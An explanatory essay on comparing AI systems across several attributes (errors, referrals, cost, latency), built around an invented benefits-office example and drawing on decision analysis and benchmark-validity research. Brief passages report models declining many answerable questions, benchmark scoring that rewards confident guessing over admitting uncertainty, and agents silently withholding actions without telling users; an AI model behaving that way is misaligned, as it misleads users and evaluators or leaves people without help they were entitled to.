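# Comparing AI systems on several attributes when no single score can be trusted

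## Why a single score can pick the wrong system

People who buy or build AI systems have to choose between candidates that differ in how often they give wrong answers, what they cost, how fast they reply, and whether they serve some groups of people worse than others. They often compare the candidates by a single number, such as a benchmark score or leaderboard rank. That number is a proxy for what the people concerned want, and it can rank the wrong system first.

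Decision analysis, the field that deals with such choices, is decades older than today's language models. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* for "normally intelligent people who want to think hard and systematically" about a real problem. Their preface distinguishes decision analysis from the study of how people actually choose and from theories of perfect reasoners. Civil servants use a version called multi-criteria decision analysis. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) presents it as a way to choose rationally between options when objectives conflict.

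### The benefits office

Suppose a benefits office wants a system to answer claimants' questions. The office, the four candidate systems and all the figures are invented.

| System | Wrong answers | Referrals to staff | Cost per question | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | $0.10 | 40 seconds |
| B | 4% | 8% | $0.04 | 10 seconds |
| C | 8% | 2% | $0.01 | 3 seconds |
| D | 5% | 10% | $0.05 | 12 seconds |

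Every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or a referral, so the share answered correctly is 100% minus the first two columns. That gives A 78%, B 88%, C 90% and D 85%. An office that ranks the systems by this share will buy C. But out of 10,000 questions, C gives 800 wrong answers, four times as many as A's 200, and nobody can work out that difference from the 90% and the 78% alone.

### Preferences, utility and trade-offs

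Each of the four columns is an attribute, meaning a way outcomes differ that matters to at least one stakeholder. A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests the choice affects. The stakeholders here include claimants, the staff who take the referrals, and the managers who answer for the budget. These groups may care about different columns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who holds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also holds X at least as good as Z. For a finite list of outcomes, these properties guarantee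 that a utility function exists, which assigns each outcome a number and gives preferred outcomes higher numbers. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no utility function, because X's number would have to be higher than itself.

Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure that quantity accurately, and later theorists derived utility from people's preferences instead. This kind of utility function only needs to record the order of those preferences, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to scores of 300, 20 and 1. Finding out how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another requires further questions.

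The basic question, as Keeney and Raiffa (1993) put it in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, is how much achievement on one objective a person would give up for a fixed improvement on another. The answer is a trade-off rate. For the benefits office, one such rate is the number of extra referrals it would accept to prevent one wrong answer.

Some comparisons need no trade-off rate. B has fewer wrong answers than D, fewer referrals, a lower cost and a shorter wait, so nobody who cares about these four attributes has a reason to choose D. One option dominates another when it is no worse on any attribute and better on at least one, so B dominates D. The options that no other option dominates, here A, B and C, form the efficient set, also called the Pareto frontier. Keeney and Raiffa warn that dominance may rule out some options but often leaves none that is best on everything, so someone still has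 to decide what to give up.

People who compare systems by the share of questions answered correctly skip that decision. The share is a proxy score, a number people measure in place of what they want, and the two can diverge. Proxies are often harmless and sometimes the only measure available. The Government Analysis Function, for example, uses distance to the nearest trunk road as a proxy for good road connections. When a proxy does go wrong, the remedy depends on how.

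### A score that leaves something out

The share answered correctly doesn't measure cost or waiting time. In the invented case, C is also the cheapest and fastest system, so including them would only strengthen the case for it. With other candidates, leaving them out could reverse the choice, and you can't tell from the score whether it has.

An accuracy score can leave out how often a system declines to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) tests whether language models decline multiple-choice questions on Arctic science when none of the options is valid. ChatGPT Astra had the highest median accuracy, 0.541, but it also declined 63.0% of the questions that did have a valid option. On another of the benchmark's accuracy measures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol scored 0.291, close to the 0.303 and 0.306 of two Gemini models, yet it abstained on only about 1% of questions, far less often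 than they did. These comparisons are descriptive, and the paper does not present the gaps as statistically significant. Still, a buyer who saw only the accuracy scores would think Sol and the Gemini models were nearly equivalent, although in a benefits office they would send very different amounts of work to the staff.

### A score that measures something badly

A score can include the right attribute but measure it poorly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes the criterion, what the evaluator wants to know about, from the metric, the mathematical function that puts a number on it. Evaluators who confuse the two can't ask whether the metric suits the criterion. For example, "wrong answers" is a criterion, while A's 2% is a value on some metric and depends on which questions the testers asked, who marked the answers and how the system was running at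 the time.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's blog post on GPT-6 Astra carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A customer who plans to run the model at a cheaper effort setting learns little from these scores about how well it will perform. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told the magazine that the model's system card, the document that should describe the tests, does not always explain them properly.

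Other metrics are too coarse. Many tests of AI agents record only whether the system completed the task, so two agents that both fail look alike even if one nearly finished. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) compared whole runs instead of end results, and the share of comparisons that ended in a tie fell from roughly 75% to 35% on average. The benefits office's count of wrong answers is also too coarse, because it treats giving the wrong closing time the same as wrongly telling a disabled claimant not to apply. If A's few errors were mostly of the second kind and C's mostly of the first, the count would mislead even a careful reader.

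### A score that weighs things wrongly

The remaining fault can occur even when every attribute is present and well measured. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example very like the invented one, comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model is ahead by two points on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

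According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore gain a point but never lose one, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise similar model that admits its uncertainty. Training to raise such scores may also encourage guessing. The scheme gives an error and an abstention the same weight, which few users would do.

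One could also call this an omission, since accuracy alone leaves out the error rate, and an omitted attribute in effect has a weight of zero. It is still useful to distinguish an omission from a wrong weight, because an omission may require new measurements, while a wrong weight requires a new judgement about measurements already made.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge whose current version dates from October 2026, shows how much the judgement matters. It reports three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the proportion of all questions that the model answers correctly, and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68%. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%. The net score rises for correct answers, falls for incorrect ones and does not change for refusals, and Gemini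 4 Carbon led with 54. The same three rules also produce three different winners for the benefits office when referrals are treated as refusals.

| System | Answered correctly | Correct minus wrong (points) | Wrong, as a share of all not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **78%** | 76 | **9%** (lowest) |
| B | 88% | **84** (highest) | 33% |
| C | **90%** (highest) | 82 | 80% |
| D | 85% | 80 | 33% |

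The right-hand column also gives B and D the same rate, one in three, even though B is better than D on all four attributes. D ties with B because it refers more questions, which increases the number its errors are divided by.

People also go wrong when they weight an attribute by how important it sounds. A British government note of 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of buying a family car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight, however important it sounds, because it does little to separate them. The note also includes a table of four options in which modest changes to the weights, the largest from 50% to 60%, turn a lead of 85 to 78.5 for one option into a lead of 83 to 82.5 for another.

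Rankings do not always change so easily. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, gives no credit to an agent that withholds every critical action but does not tell the user. When the researchers gave this silent stalling half credit, the order of the 17 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order). With full credit, the correlation fell to 0.809, and one model, Kimi K2.5, gained 24.1 percentage points on the main measure. The researchers kept the credit at zero because a silent stall leaves the user with nothing to act on. That reason is sensible, but it is a judgement about what users need, which further testing could not have supplied. Users may also differ in what they need. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that combining varied preferences into one ranking risks rewarding models that fail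 particular groups of users or particular tasks.

### Every choice implies a trade-off

If an office picks a system by instinct, its choice still implies a trade-off between wrong answers and referrals. Over 10,000 questions, moving from A to B brings 200 more wrong answers and 1,200 fewer referrals, or six fewer referrals per extra error. Moving from B to C brings 400 more wrong answers and 600 fewer referrals, or one and a half per extra error. If we set aside cost and waiting time and count every wrong answer the same, an office that picks A acts as if a wrong answer were at least as bad as six referrals. One that picks C acts as if a wrong answer were no worse than one and a half referrals, and B fits anything in between. Ranking the systems by the share answered correctly counts a wrong answer and a referral as equally bad, which is why it selects C. Cost and waiting time favour B over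 A and C over B, so including them raises both limits by an amount that depends on how much weight the office gives them.

Stating the rate openly lets other people dispute it. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks. If the instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers, one model may be best at every confidence threshold. Without a stated threshold, no model is best in general unless it is always correct. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, as long as the instructions state them.

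But a stated utility function is an estimate, and it can be wrong. The Government Analysis Function notes that when people directly rate the strength of their preferences, their answers have limited repeatability, while their rankings tend to be highly repeatable. Sometimes people have no settled preference to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in preferences: those that knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way, those that a person could close in several ways, and those that nobody can close because the advantages on each side cannot be compared on a common basis. A manager who cannot say whether a wrong answer is as bad as three referrals or five may only need to find out what happens to misinformed claimants, or may still be unable to say after finding out.

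Some of these doubts don't affect the decision. On referrals and errors alone, an estimate of three or five leads to B, but seven leads to a different system. It makes sense to spend effort on the estimate when the choice depends on it.

The order of the work follows from these difficulties. The office first decides with its stakeholders which outcomes and attributes count, since no later step can restore one that it left out. It then measures the candidates and removes the dominated ones, which requires no judgment about weights. After that, it weighs the remaining attributes, asks people for their trade-offs and, where this helps, converts errors, delays and improvements into money. Where stakeholders disagree, it has to combine their preferences or choose between them. If developers will tune systems to the score, the office also needs safeguards against that. Last, it varies the measurements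 and the weights to see whether the same system still ranks first, and returns to the weights if it does not.

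## Choosing which outcomes and attributes to compare

Which model is better depends on what it should be better at, and for whom. The benefits office would do better to decide first what it wants to happen to claimants, staff and the budget, and then look for numbers, than to keep its four existing columns, which are the sort of figures that suppliers publish and servers log.

### Ends and means

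Ralph Keeney's approach starts by separating ends from means. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, call an objective fundamental when people want it for its own sake in the decision at hand, and a means objective when it helps them get something else. Knowledge is a means objective for a student who studies only to earn more, but a fundamental objective for one who enjoys knowing the subject. Fundamental objectives are the ones to judge options by, while means objectives are more useful for thinking up new options.

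To tell them apart, the office can keep asking why something matters. Suppose a manager wants a model with a long context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so that it can read the whole benefits rulebook. That matters because it should lead to fewer wrong answers, and wrong answers matter because claimants miss payments they are owed. The office can then take the context window off its list of attributes, because scoring it would reward a system for a longer window even if its answers were no better. The office could keep asking, from missed payments to unpaid rent and beyond, but its choice of system has less effect on each further outcome. It can stop at the last outcome its choice noticeably affects.

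People often leave out important objectives when they list them from memory. Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to list the objectives that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice the students had already made. The students then ticked every relevant item on a prepared list of 28 and marked those they had already written down. The 62 who filled in the forms correctly ticked 13.6 items on average, and 7.6 of these had not been on their own lists. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the objectives they later ranked in their top five, and 10% had left out the most important one. An average of four of each student's top ten came only from the prepared list, so the additions can't all have been things the students hardly cared about, although some may have been.

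So the office should write its own list and then compare it with other people's lists. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) offers one for recommender systems, which suggest things such as songs or jobs. Besides the users and the organisation running the system, the list includes people "downstream", whom the users' choices affect, and third parties such as regulators. For the benefits office, people downstream would include a claimant's children, and third parties would include a tribunal that hears appeals. For each group, Burke and colleagues work from values to goals and then to measures.

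*From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) sorts the qualities of language models into performance, interaction, operations and governance. The office's columns all come from performance and operations. None covers privacy, which belongs to governance, or whether a claimant can trace an answer to the relevant rule, which belongs to interaction.

### Utility as a change in what people can do

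Most evaluations of AI systems stop at the quality of the output. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should measure what happens to the people who use it. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of indicators, such as the quality of a person's decisions or how much they remember later. The list is specific to a person, their goal and their setting. "Utility" here differs from the utility function described earlier because U measures what changed for someone, not how much anyone values the change.

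The "before" can be the person's ability before they ever used the system, which can reveal lasting learning or loss of skill, or their ability without it at the same date, which shows how much the system helps in the moment. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that a decision may eventually need a weighted sum of the indicators, but they treat it as a way to report the result and keep the full list as the definition, because a total can hide a group that lost out. In their hypothetical example, a company considers a coding assistant that passes 89% of its tests and speeds up work by 32%, but the assistant's utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review.

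Mondal and Bhardwaj's evidence is a collection of 28 existing cases, though elsewhere in the paper they count 24 or 25. In one, a health algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. In another, a hospital model for detecting sepsis had done well in its developer's validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. These are serious failures, but Mondal and Bhardwaj picked cases that show a gap, so the collection doesn't show how common such gaps are. Several cases involve older prediction systems, and some are plausible worries more than measured losses. All the utility figures in the paper are hypothetical.

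Mondal and Bhardwaj concede that this kind of measurement is expensive, but they don't estimate the cost. They argue that the harms it prevents cost more, and they propose cheaper substitutes, including simulated users that researchers would first check against real deployments. They also admit that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the system under test.

At the benefits office, two kinds of claimant (new and existing), two goals (finding out whether they qualify and reporting a change) and two settings (phone and web) make eight combinations. Comparing A, B and C with staff working alone for each combination requires 32 groups of people. With 100 people in each group and about half succeeding, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between two groups. Reducing that to 4 points would take about 1,200 people per group, or about 38,400 in all, before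 any follow-up months later. An office that can't afford this could measure people's outcomes only where it suspects harm, and use ordinary test questions elsewhere.

### Five tests for the list

Keeney and Raiffa's book recommends that a set of attributes be complete, operational, decomposable, non-redundant and small. A complete set covers every goal that could affect the choice. An operational set contains only attributes that decision-makers can understand and get figures for, so "trustworthiness" doesn't qualify until someone defines a scale for it.

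A set of attributes is decomposable if people can think about a few of them at a time. According to Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), one condition that makes this possible is that the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. The office's trade-offs could easily violate this condition. A manager may accept ten referrals to prevent one wrong answer if staff answer referred questions within an hour, but may accept only two if the queue is three weeks long. If the candidates would produce queues of different lengths, the office could replace the count of referrals with the total days that claimants spend waiting for staff.

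Keeping the set of attributes small can conflict with making it complete. The Australian Capital Territory Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach* recommends five to ten criteria, agreed with the main stakeholders. Some decisions need fewer. Keeney describes a hospital blood bank that compared its ordering policies on two attributes: the percentage of blood requested by doctors that the bank did not have, and the percentage of blood that went out of date.

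### Counting the same thing twice

A redundant set of attributes includes the same consequence more than once, which gives that consequence extra weight that no one chose. *Choosing the Attributes* gives the example of scoring a computer on speed, reliability, noise and "general impressions", which almost certainly reflect the other three.

Evaluators of AI systems can do the same with accuracy, recall and precision. For the benefits office, accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly. Recall is the share it answers correctly among questions that have a right answer. Since every question in the example has a right answer, recall and accuracy are equal. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, not counting referrals as answers.

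| System | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Average of accuracy and precision | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 78% | 97.5% | 87.75 | 84.50 |
| B | 88% | 88% | 95.7% | **91.83** | 90.55 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 91.8% | 90.92 | **90.61** |
| D | 85% | 85% | 94.4% | 89.72 | 88.15 |

B leads on the average of accuracy and precision. Adding recall to the average puts C first, although recall provides no new information. Accuracy and precision also overlap, since both rise with the number of right answers. The office can calculate all three measures from the shares of wrong answers and referrals, so it can keep those two columns and drop the rest.

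Two columns can move together and still measure things that matter separately. In the invented table, the cost per question is exactly 50 cents times the share of referrals for all four systems. The cost is the supplier's charge, whereas referrals matter because they take up staff time and delay the claimant's answer. If the cost were instead the wages of the staff who take the referrals, the office would be counting those wages twice. One way to check for duplication is to ask whether anyone would still care about a change in one column if the other stayed the same.

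### Splitting an attribute can add weight

Splitting an attribute into parts can change its total weight even when the parts don't overlap. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes in value trees, diagrams that break broad objectives into narrower parts. Each tree had three objectives, but the number of attributes describing them varied from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that were described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

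*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) bases a correction on one possible cause of the bias, which is that people start from equal weights and then adjust them. If they adjust too little, splitting an attribute into parts raises its total weight. With four attributes, wrong answers start with 25% of the weight. If the office splits wrong answers into errors about eligibility, deadlines and amounts, there are six attributes, and the three kinds of error start with a combined 50%.

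The size and direction of the effect in any one person are less certain. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups do not describe individuals. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing an attribute can either raise or lower its weight. Not every increase is a mistake. The business-school study suggests that a more detailed list can remind people of things they care about but had forgotten. The office can ask managers to weight wrong answers as a whole and then divide that weight among the kinds of error. If a manager gives a different total when the kinds are listed separately, the office should show them both totals and ask which they stand by.

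### Finding a scale

Once the office knows what it cares about, it needs a scale for each attribute. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy scales. A natural scale is one people already use and understand, such as dollars for cost or seconds for waiting time. A constructed scale is one someone makes for the decision, usually by describing a few levels in words. A proxy scale, like a proxy score, measures a stand-in for the attribute.

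The office could construct a scale for the severity of wrong answers:

| Level | What happens to the claimant |
|---|---|
| 1 | Can put the mistake right at no loss, as with a wrong closing time |
| 2 | Receives the right money, but late |
| 3 | Loses money for good, for instance by never applying |

The descriptions should be clear enough that two people marking the same answer would choose the same level. The numbers only give an order, so level 3 isn't necessarily three times as bad as level 1.

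According to the same paper, a good scale is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The number of complaints about wrong answers is easy to collect and understand, but it is a poor proxy because it is not direct. Many misinformed claimants never discover the mistake, and some people complain about answers that were right.

Many published measures of AI ethics are similarly indirect. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 such measures from 257 papers, drawn mainly from searches covering 2017 to 2023. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and only 25.4% the interaction between users and the output (a measure could fall into more than one category). The paper found that many of the measures had little connection to where people experience harm and came with no guidance on what level should cause concern.

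### Checking that a measure is valid

A scale can look suitable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. It differs from reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. A test made up entirely of questions about opening hours might give the office the same result every week without showing how well a system handles disability benefits.

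*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence for validity, which the office could collect for its share of wrong answers. For content validity, it would check that the test questions cover all the benefits claimants ask about, including the difficult ones. For criterion validity, it would check whether the test result predicts something outside the test, such as the number of answers that staff later have to correct. Convergent evidence would come from a second, independently written test that ranked the systems similarly. For discriminant evidence, the office would check that the scores do not simply follow something unrelated, such as the length of the answers.

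Benchmark authors often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct validity), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentages are uncertain because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. The review also explains how a convenient set of questions can mislead. The AIME mathematics exam forbids calculators, so its authors choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

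Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the labels on 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed. If the labels were informative, two "reasoning" benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a "knowledge" benchmark, but often they did not. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. They may still be valid, because their developers may have defined the same word in different but reasonable ways.

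Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for recent commercial models. A buyer who uses it to compare systems on bias may mostly be counting reasoning a second time.

Correlations between scores cannot show on their own whether two tests measure the same ability. Tests of different abilities can still rank models alike, because a developer with better data and more computing power may improve a model at both reasoning and knowledge. The buyer also needs to read the test questions and judge what it takes to answer them.

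### Attributes that nobody has measured yet

Some objectives will have no valid measure by the time the office has to choose. To avoid giving them zero weight, the office should give each one a row that states the objective, the stakeholders who care about it, the scale the office would use and the range of levels still possible. The office then weights it like any other and calculates the result at both ends of the range.

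Existing figures can sometimes narrow that range. Suppose a tenth of all questions come from claimants writing in a second language, and nobody has checked how often the systems give them wrong answers. B gives wrong answers to 4% of all questions. Even if all those errors fell on this group, B would be wrong on at most 40% of the group's questions. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 20% for A, 80% for C and 50% for D. The lower limit is zero for all four systems.

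These ranges are wide, but they already affect the comparison. B beats D on all four original attributes, yet D could still be better for second-language claimants. If the office cares about that group separately, it can't rule out D until it has tested both systems on the group's questions.

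## Ruling out options before weighing anything

The office can discard some systems without asking anyone how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose it tests B and D on questions from second-language claimants, and B does no worse than D. B already beat D on the four original attributes, so the office can discard D. That leaves A, B and C as the efficient set.

The office first rejects any system that breaks a hard limit, such as a data-protection rule. It then converts its figures to a common unit, removes the dominated systems, and weighs or prices only what is left. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) proposes much the same order for choosing the language model that runs an AI agent. British officials set out a similar order in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, discarding choices that fail critical standards and weighing trade-offs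 only if no option dominates.

An office that removes dominated systems before checking legal requirements can lose a good system. Suppose it removes D because B dominates it, and then learns that B's supplier stores data where the law forbids it. Only A and C are left, although D was lawful and neither of them dominates it. Mismatched units can also mislead an office. If D's supplier quotes $0.02 per message and B costs $0.04 per question, D looks cheaper. But if a question takes two and a half messages on average, D costs $0.05 per question, which is more than B.

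### Where to put a hard limit

In a weighted score, a good result on one attribute can make up for a bad result on another. Sometimes that trade-off is unacceptable. Siraj and Barbati apply legal limits first because efficiency can't make up for a model that isn't legally allowed to process the data. The Government Analysis Function suggests using absolute minimums to screen out options before the weighing starts, but warns against making the acceptable range narrower than necessary.

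A safety floor is useful because the people who set the weights may not be the people who get hurt. A manager under pressure to save money could weight cost so heavily that a system which often misleads claimants ranks first. A floor rules that system out whatever the weights are, and it is easy to write into a contract. Some limits also mark a point where the consequences change sharply. If staff could handle only 1,500 referrals for every 10,000 questions, A's 2,000 would exceed their capacity and the queue would keep growing.

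Most limits on error rates don't mark a break of that kind. Suppose the office rejects any system with more than 5.0% wrong answers. Over 10,000 questions, a system at 4.9% gives 490 wrong answers and one at 5.1% gives 510. The rule treats those 20 extra errors as something no saving could justify, yet it ignores the 20 that separate 4.7% from 4.9%. The British government's manual of 2009, *Multi-criteria analysis*, makes a similar complaint about people who eliminate options for weak performance on particular criteria, because their thresholds can be arbitrary. (Newer guidance replaced the manual in 2024.)

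Measurement error makes the problem with a sharp cutoff worse. If the office tests each system on 500 questions and allows at most 25 errors, the result is close to a coin toss for systems near the limit. A system with a true error rate of 4.9% passes about 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 5.1% passes about 51% of the time.

The office can test whether a limit is really a limit by imagining a system that just misses it and is perfect in every other way. If the office would accept a system with 5.1% wrong answers that was free, instant and never referred anyone to staff, then the 5% figure is a trade-off, and the office should deal with it when it sets the weights. In the example, a 5% limit would rule out C. Compared with C, B gives 400 fewer wrong answers per 10,000 questions, but it makes 600 more referrals and costs $300 more. The improvement may be worth the extra referrals and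 money, but a limit would exclude C before anyone had compared them.

The office could instead set the limit at an error rate so high that it is sure no other advantage could make up for it, perhaps 15% wrong answers. All four systems would pass. The office would still compare them on wrong answers, because a system at 2% is better than one at 8% even though both are within the limit.

### Counting per completed task

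Siraj and Barbati's main point is that language models should be compared by the resources they use per successfully completed task. Buyers usually compare what each call costs, but an agent may need dozens of calls to finish a task, and one bad step can spoil it.

Suppose a model uses r units of energy per step and gets each step right with probability ρ, independently of the other steps. A task of L steps then succeeds with probability ρ^L. On average it takes 1/ρ^L attempts to get one success, and each attempt uses r × L units. The energy used per completed task is therefore

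R = rL / ρ^L

The number of retries allowed doesn't affect R, because a stricter cap reduces the expected number of attempts and the chance of success in the same proportion. The cap does affect how often the task gets finished, so the completion rate should be handled with a hard limit.

Now compare two models. Model a is less reliable but uses less energy per step, and model b is more reliable but uses more. Model a uses less energy per completed task as long as (ρ_b/ρ_a)^L is smaller than r_b/r_a. Taking logarithms gives the task length at which they change places:

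L* = ln(r_b/r_a) / ln(ρ_b/ρ_a)

In Siraj and Barbati's example, model a gets 95% of steps right and model b gets 99% right, but model a uses a tenth as much energy per step as model b. The crossover is at ln(10) / ln(0.99/0.95) = 2.303 / 0.0412, or about 56 steps.

| Steps in the task | Model a succeeds | Model b succeeds | Energy per completed task, a ÷ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 0.10 |
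| 20 | 36% | 82% | 0.23 |
| 56 | 6% | 57% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 6.2 |

The crossover differs for energy, money and time, because two models may differ tenfold in price but only twofold in speed. Siraj and Barbati give another invented pair of models, with reliabilities of 97% and 99% per step. Per completed task, the 97% model is faster up to 16 steps, uses less energy up to 63 and costs less up to 76. It therefore dominates for tasks of up to 16 steps, and the 99% model dominates from 77 steps on. In between, the choice depends on what the buyer cares about. At 40 steps, the 97% model uses 8.1 watt-hours, costs 34 cents and takes 203 seconds per completed task, while the 99% model uses 13.2 watt-hours, costs 72 cents and takes 126 seconds.

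The buyer can immediately remove a model that is no more reliable than another and uses at least as much of every resource per step, whatever the length of the task. The buyer should apply the limits before removing any others. Suppose the 40-step task includes an irreversible payment, so the buyer allows only two attempts and wants a 95% chance of completing the task. Each attempt must then succeed at least 78% of the time. The 99% model succeeds only 67% of the time. A third model in the example, with a reliability of 99.5%, succeeds 82% of the time and is the only one that qualifies. But it uses more energy, money and time per completed task than the 99% model, so a buyer who removed dominated models first would already have removed it.

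Sometimes no model qualifies. If a task needs a 90% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, a model with a 95% success rate per step can handle at most 2 steps, and a model with a 99% rate at most 10. For longer tasks, Siraj and Barbati advise changing the task, for instance by having a person confirm each step that can't be undone.

The formula doesn't directly apply to the benefits office. It assumes that someone notices a failure and tries again, so a failure only adds the expense of another attempt. A claimant who gets a wrong answer often doesn't know it is wrong. If the office used a cost per correct answer, it would be treating wrong answers only as wasted computing time. The office does better to measure everything per question asked and list wrong answers in their own column.

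### How well the crossover formula fits

Siraj and Barbati tried the formula on 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, using two synthetic tasks. In one, the model kept a running total of a customer's order. In the other, it changed a customer's orders by calling the right software tool with the right details. Each model did 15 runs of each task, of 150 steps each, on a single graphics card, and they measured the card's energy use.

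For 72 of the 88 crossovers observed in energy per completed task, the length predicted by the formula fell inside the 95% interval around the observed length. The two lengths differed by a median of 9 steps in the order task and 4 in the tools task. Half of the 16 misses involved a model whose successful runs ended before the predicted crossover.

For orders of 20 steps, the largest model needed more than ten times as much energy per completed task as a model with 3 billion parameters. For orders of 100 steps, however, a smaller model could use more energy than a larger one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters used 39 kilojoules per completed task, compared with 10.4 for one with 8 billion. The most reliable model made about one error in 2,000 steps when adding up orders, but one in 80 when calling tools, so a buyer needs to measure reliability on tasks like its own.

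This evidence is encouraging but early. Siraj and Barbati tested the predictions on the same runs they used to calculate them, so the 72 out of 88 shows that the formula fits those runs, but not yet that it can predict new ones. With only 15 runs per model, the intervals are often wide, which makes it easier for predictions to fall inside them. The pilot included no closed models or real customers, and it measured only the graphics card's energy use.

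The assumption of a constant error rate is also rough. Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, and sometimes an early mistake causes later ones. For several mid-sized models, the share of successful runs differed by 0.3 to 0.45 from what a constant rate implies. In 48 of 188 comparisons of energy or time, the ranking of the two models reversed more than once, mostly where they were nearly tied or within the first few steps. A buyer with enough test runs can avoid the assumption by replacing ρ^L with the share of tasks of length L that the model completed.

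### Why dominance settles less as the list grows

Once the figures are comparable, comparing rows is enough to find the dominated systems. Many public-sector comparisons handle cost separately from the other criteria. The Government Analysis Function warns that an option that looks worse on everything in a table without cost may be the cheapest, so it is too early to remove it.

Dominance shows that D ranks below B, but not that it ranks below A or C, and for some offices D would be the second-best choice. An office that wants a backup supplier therefore has reason to keep D on file. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives other reasons to keep a dominated option, such as doubts about the scores or the chance that the better option will become unavailable. D would still be dominated if a new system were added, but it could become a candidate again if its supplier cut the price or B's supplier withdrew.

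The same manual says that "in practice, dominance is rare". One reason is the number of attributes. With only two attributes, if ten systems' rankings on each are random and unrelated, about three of the ten will be efficient on average. To see why, suppose the systems are ranked from best to worst on the first attribute. A system is then efficient if it beats every higher-ranked system on the second attribute. The top system always qualifies, the next has a 1/2 chance, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on down to 1/10. These chances add up to 2.9.

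Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give a rule that extends this to any number of attributes. If p(k, n) is the chance that a given option out of n is efficient on k attributes, then

p(k, n) = [p(k−1, 1) + p(k−1, 2) + … + p(k−1, n)] / n

and p(1, n) is 1/n. Multiplying p(k, n) by n gives the average number of efficient options.

| Number of attributes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
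|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient systems out of ten, on average | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 |

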